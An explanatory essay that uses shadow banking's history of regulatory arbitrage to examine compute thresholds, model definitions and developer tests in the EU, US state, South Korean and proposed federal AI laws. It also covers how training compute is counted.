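# Lessons from shadow banking for AI rules based on compute thresholds, model definitions and named developers

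## Shadow banking and what it teaches about regulatory lines

Shadow banking is bank-like lending and funding by firms or vehicles outside bank regulation. A bank takes in money that depositors can withdraw at short notice and lends it out for years. A finance company or a special-purpose vehicle can do much the same with other people's short-term money, without a banking licence or most of the rules that come with one. According to earlier research cited in *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013), shadow banking assets in this sense grew from almost nothing in 1980 to between $15 trillion and $20 trillion by 2008.

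Shadow banking is only part of the finance that happens outside banks. The Financial Stability Board (2025), which monitors the world's financial system, put the whole non-bank sector at $256.8 trillion in 2024, or 51% of global financial assets, but that total includes investment funds, trust companies and hedge funds of every kind. The Board therefore also tracks a "narrow measure", limited to activities more likely to have a bank's weaknesses, such as funding that investors can pull out in a run.

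A regulatory perimeter is the line between the firms, products or activities a rule covers and those it does not. Regulatory arbitrage means restructuring an activity so that a lighter rule applies, without much changing the activity's economic substance. Several AI laws now draw perimeters around certain models and developers. Finance has a longer record of what happens near such lines.

### The boundary problem

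An effective rule puts firms inside the regulatory perimeter at a disadvantage to those just outside, so business moves outside. The economist Charles Goodhart (2008) named this difficulty in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation*. *The fundamental principles of financial regulation*, a report written by a group of economists during the 2007–2009 financial crisis, explains the mechanism in an appendix.

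An effective rule stops firms from doing something they would otherwise do, which usually lowers their return on capital. Customers and investors then find better terms on the other side of the regulatory line, and the regulated firms open connected operations there to keep the business.

In a crisis the flow reverses. Frightened creditors move their money from unprotected firms to protected ones, which forces the unprotected firms to sell assets at whatever price they can get. The boundary therefore does harm in good years, by drawing activity away from protected firms, and in crises, by making the rush back to them more violent.

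The report rejects the idea of removing the boundary, either by regulating every financial firm alike or by regulating none. It argues that total control does not fit a market economy and that the public would not tolerate the results of wholly free banking. Regulators will therefore always have a boundary to maintain. The report also suggests that a rule may be ineffective if regulated firms are not looking for ways around it.

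### One hundred dollars of loans

Bank capital rules are an example of this. Capital is money from a bank's owners, which absorbs losses before depositors or lenders lose anything. It costs the bank more than borrowed money. The 1988 Basel Accord, an international agreement among bank supervisors, set minimum capital at 8% of risk-weighted assets (Bank for International Settlements, *History of the Basel Committee*). An ordinary business loan had a risk weight of 100%, so a bank needed at least $8 of capital for every $100 of such loans.

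Suppose instead that a conduit holds the loans. A conduit is a company that a bank sets up only to hold assets. The conduit pays for them by selling commercial paper, a form of short-term debt, mostly to money market funds. The assets typically run for three to five years and the paper for 30 days or less, so the conduit must keep selling new paper to repay the old. To reassure investors, the sponsoring bank promises to provide the money if the conduit cannot pay.

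How much capital the bank needed depended on the kind of guarantee it gave. Under a credit guarantee, the bank paid whatever the state of the conduit's assets, and US regulators treated the assets as if the bank still owned them. Under a liquidity guarantee, the bank paid only if the assets were not in default. Regulators took this to cover a temporary shortage of cash, not bad loans, and required no capital if the guarantee ran for a year or less. The Federal Register's *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (2004) changed this by requiring banks, from 30 September 2004, to count a tenth of a short-term liquidity guarantee as though it were a loan.

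| How the bank stands behind $100 of loans | Minimum capital |
|---|---|
| Loans on its own balance sheet | $8.00 |
| Conduit with a credit guarantee | $8.00 |
| Conduit with a liquidity guarantee of more than one year | $4.00 |
| Conduit with a liquidity guarantee of one year or less, before 30 September 2004 | $0.00 |
| The same short guarantee after that date | $0.80 |

These figures assume US rules, an 8% ratio and a 100% risk weight. Real programmes usually needed somewhat more capital, because most also carried a credit guarantee on 5–10% of the assets. With a 10% guarantee, the total after 2004 is $1.52 per $100 of assets: 80 cents for the credit guarantee and 72 cents for the liquidity guarantee on the remaining $90. This is still less than a fifth of $8.

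The agencies had first proposed counting 20% of the guarantee. They halved the figure after seven commenters called it too high. One of the seven used the boundary problem to argue for a weaker rule, warning that the 20% figure would put US banks at a disadvantage to foreign banks and non-bank lenders.

Acharya and colleagues explain why a liquidity guarantee, which formally left the risk of bad loans with investors, did not do so in practice. The contracts defined default by slow-moving indicators, such as a delinquency rate or a downgrade below investment grade, while the paper in circulation had a median maturity of 28 days. Investors who saw trouble coming could stop renewing and collect in full well before the assets counted as in default.

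They did so after 9 August 2007, when the French bank BNP Paribas halted withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage-backed securities. Within a day, the overnight interest rate on conduits' paper rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points above the federal funds rate, the benchmark for overnight lending between US banks. The amount of paper outstanding fell from $1.3 trillion in July to $833 billion in December. Yet no investor with a liquidity guarantee suffered a default, and 2.5% of the paper across all conduits defaulted.

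The sponsors took most of the losses. Nobody has published the total, so Acharya and colleagues assumed that the assets lost between 5% and 15% of their value. On that assumption, sponsors lost $68 billion to $204 billion, including $51.5 billion to $154.4 billion at commercial banks, while outside investors lost no more than about $5 billion. These estimates depend on the assumed loss rate, but one sponsor, State Street, reported losses that work out at 22.6% of its conduit assets, above the assumed range. Even a 5% loss on the $100 in the example would be $5, compared with 80 cents of required capital.

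### Three conditions for migration

The conduits became a public problem because three things were true of them at once, and the same conditions can be put to any other regulatory line:

1. The line makes one side cheaper.
2. A close substitute exists on the other side.
3. The risk can still reach the public.

Acharya and colleagues estimate that using a conduit saved a bank about 40 cents a year on each $100 of assets, because the bank needed less capital. Going by the fees that two banks disclosed, the conduit earned about 10 cents. With a full capital charge it would have lost about 30 cents a year, and it is hard to see why anyone would have run it.

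Money market funds wanted a safe short-term investment, and paper guaranteed by a large bank was a close enough substitute for the bank's own debt. *The fundamental principles of financial regulation* treats ease of substitution as what a regulator can most usefully influence, and recommends placing the boundary where customers are least likely to switch across it. It proposes high minimum investments or lock-up periods for hedge funds, so that ordinary savers do not start treating these funds as an alternative to a bank account.

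A substitute at a better price is enough to move business. Whether the move matters to anyone else depends on who could bear the losses, and sometimes it matters little. British bank regulators were relieved when foreign banks, not British ones, financed Canary Wharf, the large London office development. The same report would even welcome some avoidance by hedge funds, because funds that stay small to escape supervision can fail without taking a market down with them.

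Banks were exposed to the conduits' risk because they had guaranteed the conduits. But risk can also return to the regulated system without a contract. In the early 1970s, much of Britain's property lending came from "fringe banks" outside regulatory controls. When property prices collapsed in 1973, these firms failed too, and the Bank of England organised a rescue of the better ones anyway. The 1979 Banking Act then extended regulation to all banks.

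### Training compute and the lines in AI rules

A large AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. To train the model, the developer runs large amounts of text or other data through it and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The most important thresholds in current law are 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

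Larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models. A model with more parameters can represent more patterns, more data gives it more patterns to learn, and both require more compute. As developers increased the two together, prediction errors fell fairly steadily, and skills such as writing code and solving mathematical problems generally improved. Compute is also a practical measure for legislators because a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas capabilities can only be tested afterwards. But the link between compute and capability is only a tendency, since better algorithms and better data can produce the same capability with less compute.

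Developers can also use existing models to make capable new ones. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, and the student gains some of the teacher's ability at a much lower cost than training the teacher. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model to change what it does. A company that changes another developer's model is called a downstream modifier. This is easiest with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. All of these are possible sources of a close substitute under the second condition.

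AI rules use four kinds of line, often in combination:

- **Compute:** the rule applies, or presumptively applies, above a set amount of training compute.
- **Model definition:** the rule applies to models of a certain description, such as "general-purpose" or "frontier" models.
- **Company size:** the rule applies only to developers above a certain size, for example in annual revenue.
- **Named company:** the rule or commitment binds particular firms, because a regulator has picked them out or because they have signed up.

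Compute thresholds, model definitions and lists of named developers can each leave a capable model outside the rules. The model may have needed less compute than the threshold, or it may not fit the definition. Its developer may be too small, or a company that nobody thought to name.

Differences between countries give companies another way to avoid regulation. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, argues that governments competing to lead in AI will have to trade off the risk of regulatory arbitrage against the risk of fragmentation, and that companies will behave strategically in that contest. Lancieri's examples come from competition policy, privacy law, intellectual property and cloud computing, so they give a reason to expect arbitrage in AI but don't show that it has occurred.

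### Migration and avoidance

Migration is the movement of an activity or capability out of a regulatory perimeter, whatever the motive. Avoidance is migration that someone chose because of the rule.

Suppose a law applies to training runs above 10^26 operations. A developer that trims a planned run from 1.2 × 10^26 operations to 9 × 10^25 so that the law will not apply is engaging in avoidance. A rival might instead find a better training method and match last year's best models with 3 × 10^25 operations. This also moves a capability below the threshold, but it is not avoidance, because the rival would have done the same without the law.

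This distinction affects the choice of remedy. A clause against arrangements designed to escape the law might catch the developer that trimmed its training run, but it would not catch the rival, which was not trying to escape. A lower threshold would cover both developers' models, along with others that may not worry anyone.

Motive is hard to prove, but research on conduits offers a useful model. Acharya and colleagues compared cases where sponsoring conduits saved banks capital with cases where it did not. Among 126 large US and European banks, those with less equity relative to their total assets sponsored more paper with liquidity guarantees, which saved capital. There was no significant relationship for credit guarantees, which gave investors almost the same protection but saved no capital. Spain and Portugal required the same capital against conduit assets as against any others, and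 their banks sponsored no conduits.

This is good evidence, with some gaps. Credit-guaranteed paper averaged only 1.8% of these banks' equity, against 25.2% for liquidity-guaranteed paper, so a relationship there would have been hard to detect, and two countries are a small sample. The banks' behavior in 2003 is stronger evidence. US banks also had to meet a simpler test of capital against total assets, and a new accounting rule would have brought their conduits back into that total. Most of the large banks responded by selling outside investors a note that absorbed the conduit's expected losses, which by one estimate were about 0.1% of its assets. This kept the rest off the balance sheet. Citibank restructured two conduits with $93 billion of paper between them and was left with less than $1 billion of conduit assets on its books. This evidence doesn't show how much of shadow banking's wider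 growth came from regulation, but avoiding regulation was clearly a major reason banks used conduits.

Bunching is another sign to look for. *The fundamental principles of financial regulation* notes that activity tends to cluster just below the size at which a rule takes effect. A cluster of training runs slightly under 10^26 operations would be similar evidence in AI. We could infer little from that cluster about a distilled model that used a hundredth of that amount, since its developer could have chosen distillation purely to save money.

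## What brings an AI developer under the rules

Whether an AI law covers a developer depends on four points. The first is the model test, which is usually based on how much compute went into training the model. The second is the person test, which concerns who trained or supplied the model and often how big that company is. The third is when the duties start. The fourth is whether crossing the threshold settles the matter or only creates a presumption that the developer can try to rebut.

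The American laws share several terms, which appear in California's law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A frontier AI framework is a developer's written account of how it assesses and limits that risk. A transparency report is a public notice, due with each new model, that gives basic facts such as the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions.

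The table covers five laws and one bill. Each higher tier also carries the duties of the tier below it.

| Law and tier | Trigger | Main duties | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose model | Indicatively, more than 10^23 FLOP and able to generate language, or images or video from text | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | In force |
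| EU AI Act: systemic risk | Presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Model evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | In force |
| California SB 53: frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports; incident reports within 15 days | In force |
| California SB 53: large | Also more than $500 million revenue in the previous calendar year | Published framework; summaries of risk assessments | In force |
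| New York RAISE Act: frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act: large | Also more than $500 million revenue in the previous calendar year | As in California, and a disclosure statement filed with the state | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315: frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
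| Illinois SB 315: large | Also more than $500 million revenue in the previous calendar year | As in New York, and a yearly independent audit | Signed; framework and audit duties start in 2028 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act: safety duty | At least 10^26 operations, with further conditions | Risk assessment and reduction, incident monitoring, report to the science ministry | In force |
| FRONTIER Act: frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours | Proposed |
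| FRONTIER Act: large | Also more than $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI development spending over 36 months | Published framework, yearly audit, registration | Proposed |
| FRONTIER Act: very large | Also more than $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI development spending over 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body | Proposed |

### In force, signed or proposed

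The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, although the government promised at least a year without fines. California's SB 53 is the oldest of the three state laws. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025).

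Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's original RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, having already agreed with legislative leaders to change it, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). She has since signed the amended version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois law, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models.

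The only federal measure is a bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. The House referred it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The figures in the table come from the July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) and may change. The sponsors are rewriting the bill, and Trahan published a new summary on 19 November without the full text (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Unless Congress passes it first, the bill lapses in early January 2027, when the new Congress begins with Democratic majorities in both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

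The July version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as that clause's targets. According to the November summary, the rewrite would keep state laws that protect the public more than the federal law does.

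### The model test

The three state laws and the FRONTIER Act define a frontier model in almost the same words. It must be a foundation model, which means that the developer trained it on a broad data set, designed it to produce general output, and made it adaptable to a wide range of tasks. It must also have taken more than 10^26 operations to train, including the original training run and later work such as fine-tuning. A model must meet all of these conditions, so one built only to predict the shapes of proteins would fall outside the definition however much compute it used.

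The EU sets two compute thresholds, both lower than the American one. The Act describes a general-purpose model as one that shows significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Since that is hard to measure, the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 offer a rule of thumb based on whether a model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. This figure is a thousandth of the American one and is only indicative. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP would normally fall outside the definition because it does one narrow job, and an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP could still meet it. The heavier duties start at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure.

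Under New York's original law, a smaller model counted as a frontier model if its developer spent at least $5 million distilling it from one, regardless of whether its training compute passed 10^26, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended text, in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no such test, so a distilled model now counts only if its training compute passes 10^26. New York thus gave up a rule aimed directly at one of the close substitutes for a frontier model.

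### The person test

In the EU, the duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model or has it developed, and puts it on the European market under its own name. This covers providers of any size, even if they give the model away. In the US, the duties fall on whoever trained the model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that a company is not a frontier developer if it only uses, hosts or licenses other developers' models, or builds applications on them. New York also exempts its accredited universities when they do academic research, and its law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

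South Korea's term, "AI business operator", is wider. It covers companies that develop AI and companies that sell products using AI from someone else.

The three states then class a frontier developer as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. Counting their revenue blocks the simplest equivalent of a bank's conduit, because a company with revenue above $500 million could not avoid the threshold by putting its frontier model into a subsidiary with no sales.

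The FRONTIER Act also counts affiliates, but the July text defines them as companies linked through an intermediary. Read literally, this definition leaves out a parent company that owns the developer directly. This is probably a drafting error, since the state laws cover both direct and indirect control.

New York's original law classed a developer as large if it had spent more than $100 million in total on compute to train frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment replaced this test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company with a very expensive model but few customers therefore no longer counts as large.

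Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer must pass both a revenue test and a spending test to move up a tier, so a lab with no revenue stays in the lowest tier whatever it spends. The spending test covers AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation. Both tests use totals over 36 months, so the revenue needed to count as large averages only about $17 million a year. This is far below the states' $500 million, so the $1 billion spending test is harder for most companies to meet.

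The person test also affects enforcement. New York's civil penalties for breaking the reporting and transparency rules apply only to large frontier developers, although smaller ones also have duties under the law. California's penalties also apply only to large frontier developers, with a maximum of $1 million (BillTrack50, 2025). An earlier version of the Illinois bill, the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also penalised only large developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, any frontier developer could owe up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation.

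California's legislators knew their law left some developers out. They acknowledged in its opening findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need further legislation.

### When the duties start

In California and New York, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training, if it intends to use enough compute to pass the threshold. These laws have to refer to intention because the developer has not yet used that compute. The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act cover a developer that has "initiated" or "initiates" training but don't mention intention, so it is less clear when they begin to cover a developer partway through a long run.

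This will make little difference to most developers, because a transparency report is due only when they deploy the model. Deploying means making the model available to someone outside the company, unless the main purpose is development or testing. A developer that never deploys its model never has to publish a report. Large developers, but not smaller ones, must still send the authorities summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

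Incident reports could be due earlier, but the states define reportable incidents narrowly. Under one part of the definition, theft of a frontier model's parameters counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, although other parts might cover some thefts. The FRONTIER Act would count any unauthorised access to the parameters.

The rules assess company size on a separate schedule. If a frontier developer's revenue rises from $100 million in 2027 to $3 billion in 2028, it becomes a large developer under the state laws on 1 January 2029, because those laws count only the previous calendar year's revenue. The FRONTIER Act would instead check the totals on the first day of every month and give a newly large developer 90 days to publish a framework, or until a year after enactment if that is later.

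The EU's deadline is shorter. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that its model will reach it. Since developers plan large training runs in advance, they may have to notify the Commission well before a run ends.

California has at least recognised that timing is a problem. From 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. According to AGORA's text of the law, the department must consider whether developers can tell before training whether the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check who is covered.

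### Conclusive lines and rebuttable presumptions

Under the American laws, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations is in the frontier category even if its developer shows that it is harmless, and a model trained with fewer is outside it even if the state shows that it is dangerous. The FRONTIER Act's definition works the same way.

The EU's AI Act puts a model in its top category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them, but this presumption is rebuttable. In its notification, the provider can present evidence that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the case too weak, the model stays in the category. The Commission can also designate models trained with less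 compute.

South Korea's rules cover only systems that reach a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Under the decree and the ministry's criteria, a system must also use leading-edge technology and be able to affect life, safety or basic rights widely and seriously.

A conclusive threshold is easy to apply, and developers can tell whether the rules cover them, but it is also easy to avoid. A developer that cuts a training run to just under 10^26 operations falls entirely outside the state laws if it has no other frontier model. In Europe, cutting a run to just under 10^25 would avoid the presumption and the duty to notify, but the developer might still fall within the category.

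### Three invented developers

Consider three developers that offer their models in the EU, South Korea and all three states:

- A rich company has $8 billion in yearly revenue. Its most compute-heavy model is a general text model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations.
- A start-up lab has no revenue. It has spent $1.5 billion on AI development in three years, including $300 million on compute for a general model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, which it offers free of charge.
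- A small company has $5 million in yearly revenue. It takes an open-weight model that someone else trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it for legal work, using another 10^22.

The New York and Illinois answers apply from January 2027, and the FRONTIER Act answers assume that Congress passes the July text.

| | Rich company | Lab without revenue | Small company adapting an open model |
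|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumed systemic risk | Presumed systemic risk | Not the provider of a new model |
| California SB 53 | Outside | Frontier developer, not large | Probably outside |
| New York RAISE Act | Outside | Frontier developer, not large | Probably outside |
| Illinois SB 315 | Outside | Frontier developer, not large | Probably outside, but less clearly |
| South Korea AI Basic Act: safety duty | Outside | Inside if the system meets the other conditions | Unclear |
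| FRONTIER Act | Outside | Lowest tier | Probably outside, but less clearly |

The rich company trained its model with 5 × 10^25 operations, which is five times the EU threshold and half the American one. It has the EU's heaviest duties but none under the American laws, where revenue matters only if a company has trained a frontier model. If it then trained a second model above the American threshold, it would become a large frontier developer and have to publish a framework. That framework would apply only to its frontier models, so it still would not cover the first one.

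The lab has the more compute-heavy model, but its duties in the United States are lighter than its spending might suggest. It must publish a transparency report and report serious incidents, but it does not need a framework or an audit, and the New York and California penalty clauses do not apply to it. New York's original law would have treated it as a large developer because it spent three times the $100 million threshold on compute.

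The FRONTIER Act would put it in the lowest tier because it has less than $50 million in revenue, despite its $1.5 billion in spending. The Secretary of Commerce could still suspend or restrict its model, or any other frontier developer's, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

The small company is the hardest to classify, because it offers a model that took a great deal of compute to train but did almost none of the training itself. The Commission's guidelines normally treat a downstream modifier as the provider of a new model only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. The original model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, and the company used one ten-thousandth of that threshold.

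The American texts count fine-tuning together with the original run, which could put the adapted model above 10^26. But the California and New York laws require the developer itself to have used, or intend to use, enough compute to pass that threshold, and this company did not. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, instead refers to a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". This most naturally refers to the company's own compute, but a regulator could argue that the specifications include the original run. The FRONTIER Act has nearly the same wording. Even on the regulator's reading, the company would owe only the basic duties, because it is far too small to count as large under either text.

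South Korea's safety duty depends on a system's cumulative compute and applies to AI business operators, which include companies that use other developers' AI. The duty could therefore apply to the small company, even though it trained almost nothing, if its legal product also met the ministry's other conditions.

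## How training compute is counted

Bank-sponsored conduits were profitable because regulators counted short-term liquidity guarantees as zero when setting capital requirements. The rules for counting training compute also set some items at zero. Whether a model passes 10^25 FLOP can depend on whether the count includes the compute used to generate its training text with another model.

The fullest official rules for counting training compute are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which also contain the 10^23 rule of thumb. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. There is no sign of a later version. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives 2026 dates for guidelines on general-purpose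 models, but it describes the same 10^23 test, and the Commission still listed only the July 2025 documents in late August 2026.

### Two formulas

Developers usually estimate training compute in one of two ways. One starts from the design of the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training compute, C, is about 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters and 12 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

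The other formula starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they run, H is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U is utilisation, the share of that peak the chips achieve. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of about 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would take about 21 days to perform the same 7.2 × 10^24 operations.

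The design formula works best for "dense" models, which use every parameter on every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters on each token. Suppose such a model has 1 trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them on each token, and trains on 15 trillion tokens. Counting all the parameters gives 9 × 10^25 FLOP, while counting only the active ones gives 4.5 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) says the lower figure is correct. The study was written for the Commission's Joint Research Centre but does not represent the Commission's position. The hardware formula avoids the problem of which parameters to count because idle parameters take up no chip time.

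Low-precision arithmetic causes more trouble for the hardware formula. Chips work faster on numbers stored with fewer bits, and moving from 16-bit to 8-bit roughly doubles their peak speed. A developer that trains in 8-bit but enters the 16-bit peak will report about half the true figure. The design formula has no term for precision, so it gives the same result at either precision.

The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, advises the same in its *Issue Brief*. Erben and colleagues do not always do so. For some models with one-bit parameters, they suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall to about 0.16, a 38-fold reduction. But they derived this figure from energy use, and an operation that uses less energy is still one operation. On their figure, a run of 3 × 10^26 operations would count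 as about 8 × 10^24 and fall below both the EU and the American thresholds.

The design formula is harder to apply to reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the developer adjusts its parameters according to how well each attempt scores. Generating an attempt takes about two operations per parameter per token, and the developer may then discard most of the attempts. Applying the formula only to the tokens the model learns from omits the compute used to generate attempts, including the discarded ones.

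The omission can be very large. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and only about 10^11 to train on it, so counting only the training step would have missed more than 99% of the compute. The omitted share has been smaller for language models, but it is growing. They estimate that fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, the long first run on broad data. For DeepSeek's R1, a later model that reasons at length before answering, they estimate that work after pre-training took about 20% of the compute budget.

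The hardware formula includes the discarded attempts, as long as the developer controls the chips. But it can also include tests and other jobs that ran on the same machines, and the formula gives no way to separate them afterwards.

### What goes into the count

The American definitions list only the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The Commission starts from the broader principle that developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, and then lists exceptions.

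| Item | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues | US state laws and FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | No separate rule | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data | Counts unless the data is public | No rule | Omitted if other developers could reuse the data | No express rule |
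| Training a reward model | Omitted | No rule | Omitted unless the two models train together | No express rule |
| The teacher's own training | Omitted | No rule | Omitted | No express rule |
| Failed experiments and discarded runs | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | No express rule |
| Merged models | Add all the parts | Add the parts if they then train together | Depends on the method | No express rule |
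| Permitted imprecision | 30% | Less than 5% | Items under 20% in total need no detailed tracking | None stated |

The Commission's broad principle applies to the 10^25 test. For the 10^23 test, developers count only compute that directly updates the model's parameters, so the same model can have two different "training compute" figures.

**Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.** The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model, from the start of the main pre-training run onwards, as work on the same model. Releasing an update does not reset the compute total, so a model that launches below 10^25 can pass it a year later. Providers must therefore keep monitoring the total.

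**Synthetic data** is text or other data that a model generates for use in training. The AI Act's recitals count the compute used to generate it toward the cumulative total. The Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data, because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other data on the internet. For private data, developers must also count the compute used for samples they reject. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count, but none count if the experiment fails and the developer discards everything.

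Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to generate synthetic text that another developer could reuse, just as nobody counts the effort of the people who wrote the rest of the training data, though they acknowledge that the recital supports counting it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, estimates that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% of its pre-training compute, which it considers an unusually high share. The guidelines also give no method for dividing this compute when a developer uses one data set for five models. Read literally, they would add the full amount to each model.

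**Reward models.** A reward model scores another model's answers during reinforcement learning. The Commission does not count the compute used to train it. The compute used to run it probably does count under the general principle, since it is not on the list of exceptions. Epoch AI, in an article with Google DeepMind writers, criticises leaving out the training compute because the quality of the scores helps determine what the main model learns. OpenAI researchers, for instance, partly credited reward models for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

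**A teacher's own training.** The compute used to train a teacher model is the largest amount that the Commission's rules count as zero. A student model's developer counts the compute the teacher used to generate private training data, but not the compute used to train the teacher. Erben and colleagues defend leaving it out because nobody can reliably work out how much of a student's ability comes from the teacher's training. A teacher may also have dozens of students, and adding its full training compute to each of them would give small models enormous compute totals.

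The Commission's rules are less settled when a company distils its own model. Its guidelines mention distillation as one reason it is hard to say where a model begins and ends, and treat a provider's later development of a model as part of the same model. Read broadly, this could mean that a student and its teacher count as one model when the same company made both, although the exemption for the teacher's training suggests that they don't.

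**Failed and discarded runs.** The Commission does not count compute used for research that improves a model only through what the staff learned from it. It also does not count evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, so safety testing does not move a developer closer to the threshold. Erben and colleagues advise against also exempting safety training, because it often makes a model more capable.

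**Merged models.** Suppose a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model. The Commission would add up their training compute, giving 10^26. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest model, giving 10^25, because merging tends to reuse abilities the models already have. They acknowledge that developers could hide compute this way and say regulators might then have to change the rule. If the merged models share a base, Erben and colleagues would count the base once and add the extra training for each version.

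The Forum would add together the training compute of the parts if the developer trains them further as one model. If the parts only work side by side, as with a chatbot and a separate safety filter, it would count the compute for each one separately.

### A worked example

Consider a developer whose new model has 100 billion parameters. Its training has three parts:

- Pre-training on 12 trillion tokens takes 6 × (100 × 10^9) × (12 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP.
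- Reinforcement learning, including the discarded attempts, takes 2.0 × 10^24.
- A teacher with 400 billion active parameters writes 3 trillion of the training tokens. Generating text takes two operations per parameter per token, so this comes to 2 × (400 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^12) = 2.4 × 10^24.

The last row of the table also assumes that the teacher trained on 15 trillion tokens, which would have taken 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

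| Counting method | Total FLOP | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, synthetic data private | 1.16 × 10^25 | Yes |
| European Commission, synthetic data public | 9.2 × 10^24 | No |
| Erben and colleagues, reusable synthetic data | 9.2 × 10^24 | No |
| Epoch AI's usual method, pre-training plus post-training | 9.2 × 10^24 | No |
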